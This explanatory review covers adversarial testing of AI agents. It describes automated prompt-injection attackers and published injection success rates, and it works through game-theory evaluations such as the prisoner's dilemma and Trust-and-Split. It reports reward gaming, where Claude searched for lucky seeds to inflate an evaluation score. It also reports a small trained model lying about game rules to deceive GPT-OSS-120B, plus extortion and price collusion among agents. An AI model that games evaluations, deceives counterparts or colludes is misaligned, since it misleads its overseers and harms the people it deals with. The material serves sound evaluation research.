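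The agents mostly combined and tuned attacks that people had already published, and did much worse when they started with only one. Late in one run, Claude began to game the evaluation, for example by searching for lucky random seeds. This improved its score on the training request but didn't help on new ones. Testers therefore need to measure an automated attacker on cases it hasn't seen, just as they do with the agents they evaluate.

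These results refute the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but people still have an advantage in some settings. Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers succeeded more often than automated search, though they note that simple algorithms find adversarial examples for image classifiers far more reliably than people do. The AutoAdvExBench results come from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so current agents would probably break more of the defences. *Claudini* proposes a search by such agents as the minimum test for any new defence. This seems reasonable, provided that developers treat surviving the search as only a first step.

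### What laboratories report

AI companies now use both stored attacks and attackers that adapt, but some publish much more detail than others. Anthropic has reported attacks by invited outside experts (red teaming), tests with adaptive attackers, and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses.

Some of its results show how the success rate of prompt injections rises with the number of attempts. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

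| Model and setting | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, with safeguards | – | – | – | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | – | – | 0% |

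The rows can't rank the two models, because the settings differ, but they do show how little a single attempt reveals. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would reach 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate was close to 38% after 10 attempts but only 63% after 100. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some cases and were much harder in others, so the real curve lies between those of Agent A and Agent B.

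VentureBeat compared companies' safety documents and found no common attack budget. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks delivered through connected services. Meta used AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6 found low failure rates for direct injections but higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies' models because the attackers, budgets and settings all differ.

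Public competitions offer a better comparison because many models face the same pool of attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one on prompt injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Their paper, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that attacks succeeded against every model. That averages about 21,000 attacks per model, far more than the 200 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Contestants may still have put more effort into some models than others, so the organisers would need to report attempts and success rates for each model.

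Even thousands of failed attacks provide little evidence about how a system would withstand a different kind of attacker. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made this point about a system that had survived 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each probably had less than a 0.05% chance of success, since a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. That limit applies only to attempts like those already made. Willison still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

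## Games in which both sides can gain

In poker, chess and Go, an adversary that wins as much as it can also leaves its opponent with as little as possible. But in trade, negotiation and resource sharing, both players can do well or both can do badly. A tester who trains an adversary for such a game has to decide what to reward it for, and whether anyone the agent will deal with in real use could practise against the agent in the same way.

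Czempin and Gleave expect agents trained in these games to be easier to exploit than agents trained in zero-sum games, because they may have learned to cooperate in ways that others can take advantage of.

### What the adversary should want

A payoff-minimising adversary tries to make the agent earn as little as possible, even if this lowers its own payoff, while a selfish adversary tries to earn as much as possible, whatever happens to the agent. As before, u(p, s) is the agent's payoff, and w(p, s) is the adversary's.

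- Payoff-minimising adversary: the s that makes u(p, s) smallest
- Selfish adversary: the s that makes w(p, s) largest

In both cases the tester records u(p, s). In a zero-sum game w = −u, so the two adversaries are the same, but in other games they can behave very differently. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) measures exploitability in zero-sum games and uses the selfish adversary in other games. If that adversary has several equally profitable replies, the paper assumes it picks the one that is best for the agent, though a cautious tester could assume it picks the one that is worst for the agent.

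*Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) suggests another aim for the adversary, which would earn 1 if the agent fails to cooperate by the end of the game and 0 otherwise.

### A ten-round prisoner's dilemma

The choice of aim matters a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma, the game from Axelrod's tournaments. As in the tournaments, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, and the tester compares an agent that always defects, one that plays tit for tat and one that always cooperates. The suite consists of the same three strategies.

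| Evaluated agent | Payoff-minimising adversary | Selfish adversary | Suite: always defect | Suite: tit for tat | Suite: always cooperate | Suite mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 50 | 24.7 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 27 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The payoff-minimising adversary defects in every round against all three agents. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then defects too, so it earns 0 + 9 × 1 = 9.

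The selfish adversary also defects throughout against the two agents that never change their behaviour. Against tit for tat, it does better by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when tit for tat can no longer retaliate. The adversary then scores 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 and tit for tat scores 27. If the adversary defected earlier, it would gain 2 points in that round but lose at least as many later.

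No agent can do better than always-defect against a payoff-minimising adversary. An adversary that defects in every round holds any agent to at most 1 point a round, so no agent can guarantee itself more than 10 points over ten rounds. An agent that never cooperates therefore gets the top score on this test, while tit for tat scores one point less because it cooperates in the first round.

The suite favours the defector for a different reason. One of its three members lets the defector take 50 points, which outweighs the 16 points the defector loses by provoking tit for tat. The defector leads at any game length, because its total against the suite over n rounds is 7n + 4 and tit for tat's is 7n − 1. But adding a second copy of tit for tat to the suite reverses the order, with tit for tat averaging 24.75 points per game and the defector 22. The ranking therefore depends on what proportion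 of exploitable opponents the tester happens to include.

A wider suite makes that less likely to decide the result. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 fixed strategies, only one of which cooperates unconditionally. They include grim trigger, which always defects once its opponent has defected, and a version of tit for tat that doesn't retaliate for one defection in ten. As in TERMS-Bench, every model plays against the same strategies.

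### Why cooperation needs its own score

Tit for tat ranks first by a wide margin against the selfish adversary, but this adversary can also reward bullying. For example, an agent might defect for seven rounds and then cooperate for three, but switch to defecting for the rest of the game as soon as the other player defects. A selfish adversary that defects from the start earns 10. If it instead cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, it earns 0 in each of the first seven rounds, then 3, 3 and 5, for a total of 11. It therefore cooperates while the agent defects, and the agent earns 41.

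This bully also earns 10 against a payoff-minimising adversary, which is the most any agent can guarantee. It therefore scores at least as well as tit for tat on both adversary tests. Yet two copies of it defect against each other in every round and earn 10 each, whereas two copies of tit for tat earn 30 each. In practice, an adversary that learns by trial and error might never discover that it gains by accepting seven rounds without a point, and the bully would then score only 10.

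A tester has to report both cooperation and resistance to exploitation. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) adopts three requirements for an agent that learns in such games. The agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen set of opponents, average at least a safe payoff against anyone, and, when it plays a copy of itself, reach an outcome where neither could do better without hurting the other. Always-defect meets the safety requirement but fails the last one.

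An agent that offers to cooperate first can't be perfectly safe, but the risk it takes can be small. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis et al., 2021) calls a strategy ε-safe if no opponent can push its expected payoff more than ε below the amount it could have guaranteed. Tit for tat is 1-safe in the ten-round game because it can end up with 9 instead of the guaranteed 10. Always cooperating is only 10-safe because it can end up with 0.

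Roman and colleagues compare cooperation to an investment. Cooperating in the first round risks 1 point. If the other player cooperates too, the agent earns 3, which is 2 more than it could have guaranteed. The other player could then betray it twice, and it could still finish with 3 + 0 + 0 + 7 × 1 = 10. An agent that risks only its winnings in this way can cooperate more and more as the game goes on. Roman and colleagues show that accepting a small initial risk is enough for nearly full cooperation in the long run.

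A cooperation score also depends on the partner, because agents can want to cooperate and still disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) reports one pairing in which agents scored 0.82 on a normalised scale when they shared an idea of fairness and 0.12 when they did not. An agent that punishes every departure from its own idea of fairness may be difficult to cooperate with, even if that makes it hard to exploit.

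High cooperation can be a bad sign. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, describe two purchasing agents that settle into splitting prices, which helps both their employers but raises costs for consumers. They therefore penalise exploitability, collusion and harm to outsiders separately. They measure exploitability against a fixed pool of adversaries, such as always-defect, and acknowledge that this doesn't give the true worst case.

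### Exploiting GPT-OSS-120B

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a paper they have since revised, tested language models against both stock opponents and newly trained ones. Their main game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round, two players divide ten coins:

1. Each player privately receives a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1.
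2. Each player sends the other a message, which may be true or false.
3. Both players say at the same time how many coins they want.
4. Both hands and both claims become public, so a player can catch a lie and retaliate in the next round.

Players who tell the truth and give every coin to whoever values it more each average 50 points a round. Two players who always claim everything average 27.5.

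Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and set it to low reasoning effort. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, to earn as much as possible against it. On average over three seeds, the small model did badly at first but began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps of 64 games each, or about 3,200 games. The gap kept growing after that.

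The small model had learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it would sometimes tell GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In its written reasoning, it worked through the arithmetic of the split but didn't consider that the other player might be deceiving it. It might have caught the lie with more reasoning effort, but the experiment didn't test that.

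The same training worked against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model available only through the company's paid service. Exploitation began after about 150 steps, and the trained model again won by misstating which hand beats which. This result comes from a single seed, because the run cost about $300 in fees and OpenAI limits how fast customers can send requests.

### Agents that retaliate

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen agents with a method called Advantage Alignment, which is meant to produce agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them. A player's advantage at some point in a game is how much better it did from then on than in other games with the same random draws. Ordinary training reinforces moves that give the agent itself a positive advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

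credit for a move = own advantage + β × γ × (other player's advantage) × (discounted sum of own earlier advantages)

The constant β sets the strength of the new term, and γ makes distant rounds count for less. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, the last factor is positive and the agent earns extra credit for moves that help the other player. If the game has gone badly, the agent earns extra credit for moves that hurt the other player. The agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. With β set to 0, the agent became greedy in every run.

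In Trust-and-Split, the stock opponents were other trained models, because a simple program can't hold the conversation. The cooperators had learned to maximise the two players' combined points, and the defectors to maximise their own. The table shows average points per round over eight seeds.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
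| Advantage Alignment against a cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment against a defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator with itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator against a defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector with itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Advantage Alignment agents gave up little to defectors, which took most of the value when they played against cooperators. In a version of the game without messages, where the stock defector was a program that always claimed everything, the agents scored 82.0 and the defector 86.5. When an unconditional cooperator played the same defector, it scored 68.3 and the defector 141.7. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs and ten rounds used in the example above, the agents lost the first round to a defector and then defected too.

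New adversaries trained against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate over eight seeds, because cooperating earned them more than cheating and being punished for it. Adversary training did succeed against GPT-OSS-120B, which serves as a positive control. However, the adversary was a small model, and a more capable one might find a lie that works on these agents.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment seeds turned greedy. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged about the same with their own copies as defectors playing each other. If those two scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46 to produce the overall mean of 41.6, so the mean describes neither group well. A test of exploitation alone would have missed this failure. The greedy agents would even have looked better on such a test, since an agent that always claims everything gets 27.5 against a defector, while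 the eight agents averaged 26.2.

The method may also be hard to apply to other models. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down.

### What the stock opponents would have shown

Most of the Advantage Alignment agents cooperate with cooperators and lose little to defectors, so tests against the stock opponents alone would have led to roughly the right conclusion. Training adversaries against these agents also showed that a selfish learner ends up cooperating with them. Tests with a fixed defector could not have shown this, because it defects no matter how badly it scores.

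Piche and colleagues report no games between GPT-OSS-120B and the stock defectors, so its score against them is unknown. But a good score would have meant little. Piche and colleagues observed that models trained by the ordinary method told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Such opponents test whether a model stands up to greedy opponents, but not whether it can be persuaded that scissors beat rock. A designer would have had to think of that lie to include it in a suite. Now that training has uncovered it, a tester can add the lying model to a suite.

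### When the adversary's gain isn't the agent's loss

An adversary can earn more without making the agent earn less. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to bargain over contracts with 7 to 10 terms. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. On others, the two sides have different priorities, so both can gain if each gives way where it cares less.

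Four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 trained as sellers against frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers, then faced two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The table shows how some of the results changed from those of the untrained seller of the same size. Each side's payoff runs from 0 to 1, and the figures cover only negotiations in which both the trained and the untrained seller reached a deal.

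| Trained seller | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion parameters, standard learning rate | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 31 billion, tripled learning rate | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion, tenfold learning rate | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

The two larger sellers gained almost the same amount, but one cost its buyers nearly twice as much as the other. A tester who recorded only the adversary's winnings would have judged the two equally dangerous. The smallest seller's gain came entirely from the buyers' share. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once, so the differences might partly reflect luck in training.

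### Can real counterparts practise against the agent?

The main objection to retraining an adversary on each agent is that real counterparts can't do it. Most people who deal with a company's purchasing agent will never have a frozen copy to play against thousands of times. They may meet it once, without knowing which model runs it. If so, a test like the one on GPT-OSS-120B measures a danger that hardly anyone faces, and a suite of likely opponents would be more informative.

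The strength of this objection depends on how many games a counterpart can play against the agent, which varies widely. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B and play against it privately for as long as their hardware allows, and the developer can't slow them down or notice. The attack took about 56 hours per seed on a single graphics processor.

A model behind a paid service is better protected, though perhaps not by much. If an attacker earned ten cents a deal from a lie that works on GPT-5 nano, 3,000 deals would cover the $300 in fees. Rate limits slow an attacker, and they stopped the researchers from repeating the run. A developer could also look for accounts that play the same game thousands of times. But an attacker could spread the games across many accounts, so each conversation might look like a one-off even though the attacker was repeatedly playing against the same policy.

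A counterpart can also train against a stand-in for the agent it will face. Bergemann and colleagues warn that training against one fixed opponent may teach strategies that work only on that opponent, which would limit this kind of attack. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer to haggle over Amazon products with a single seller, an untrained copy of the same model, and found that much of the skill carried over to other sellers. The score is roughly the share of the surplus the buyer captures, counting failed deals as 0.

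| Buyer | Against the practice seller | Against GPT-5.4, never met in training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30-billion-parameter model | 0.766 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 |

The trained buyer's score fell by almost half against the new seller, but so did the score of GPT-5.4 as a buyer, which had trained against neither seller. GPT-5.4 is therefore probably a tougher seller. The trained buyer still captured about twice as much as GPT-5.4 did from either seller, although it closed fewer deals with the new one (75%, compared with 91%). Rate limits on an agent therefore don't protect it from someone who has learned to bargain hard elsewhere.

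More specialised tricks may work less well against new opponents. The smallest seller in Tabacof and Joglekar's table, trained at ten times the standard rate, scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. For other sellers of its size, the gap was 0.032 to 0.079. The seller with the larger gap had practised against two buyers, both GPT models, so it may have learned to exploit a weakness that OpenAI's models share. The experiment used only one test buyer from each company, so it can't distinguish a weakness shared by a company's models from a quirk of one model.

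### Learning from a few encounters

Some counterparts can adapt to an opponent within a handful of games. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read what happened in each game and update a short memo about the opponent. A second, frozen model uses the memo in the next game. Over five six-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, the second model won by an average of 0.43 rounds without the memo and 3.28 with it. In limit hold'em, it lost an average of 1.36 chips without the memo and gained 2.03 with it.

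Just showing the player all its earlier games didn't help in rock-paper-scissors, so most of the benefit came from having learned what to look for. The opponents followed written strategies with habits an observer could spot, and both games are zero-sum. An agent with subtler habits would be harder to read in five games. But a long-term trading partner could observe far more than five games, without access to the agent's weights or any retraining of its own. Agents in the simulated tariff negotiations of Kong and colleagues already keep profiles of their partners from one episode to the next and turn to others after a failed delivery.

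Anonymity makes this harder, as it did on AlphaStar's ladder. But it also keeps the agent from knowing who cheated it last time, so it can't punish them or refuse to deal with them.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat cooperates, just as always-cooperate does, so a selfish adversary takes 5 points and leaves it with none. The adversary has no chance to learn about the agent, but it also has no reason to fear retaliation. A tester therefore can't treat a good result in a ten-round game as evidence of how the agent would do in a one-off deal.

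### Agents that adapt or keep learning

So far, the agent has not changed while the adversary learned. A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour during a game as it reads what the other player does. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this adaptation can create a weakness, even though it might seem to protect the model.

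They trained an agent on the prisoner's dilemma against many random strategies until it could work out an opponent's strategy within a 100-round game and respond to it. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, steering the adaptive agent into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the points. The bully in the ten-round example relies on the same principle, since its victim scores slightly more by giving in than by fighting back. A suite of fixed strategies wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the adaptive agent had learned to do well against such opponents.

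When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionists against each other, both became more cooperative. Agents that trained against a mixture of other learners and random strategies learned to cooperate if they didn't know which they faced, but to defect if they did. Agents also learned to defect if they trained against only one other learner.

A partner can also exploit an agent that updates its weights from experience, by learning to influence those updates. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of Google's small Gemma 2 model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One copy updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other trained over runs of five games, so it could learn how its own moves affected those updates. The second copy scored 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners scored 1 point each. In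 a stag hunt, where both players do best by trusting each other, the same kind of influence raised both players' averages from 1.30 to 3.96.

Fixed suites and ordinary exploiter tests both freeze the agent, so neither can detect this weakness. If a company plans to keep training its agent on the agent's interactions with others, the tester has to leave that training on and let the adversary play across several updates.

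### Matching the test to the deployment

The right adversary depends on who will deal with the agent, what they want and how much practice they can get.

| Deployment | Test that fits |
|---|---|
| The weights are public, or anyone can query the model cheaply | Train a selfish adversary on the agent itself, with as many games as an attacker could afford |
| The agent is private but deals repeatedly with the same partners | Let the adversary practise on similar models and keep notes, but limit its games with the agent to a realistic number |
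| Deals are anonymous, one-off and subject to strict limits | Use a fixed suite weighted by how common each type of opponent is, and include exploiters trained on similar agents |
| Some rivals would pay to see the agent fail | Train a payoff-minimising adversary |
| The agent keeps learning after release | Train an adversary that can influence the agent's updates |

Many agents fit more than one row. A shopping assistant built on a downloadable model might deal with each seller only once, but a seller who guesses which model it uses can practise on a copy. If the assistant's instructions and tools are secret, this practice won't match the real negotiation exactly. A tester can imitate this by training the adversary on the downloadable model and then measuring how well it does against the finished assistant.
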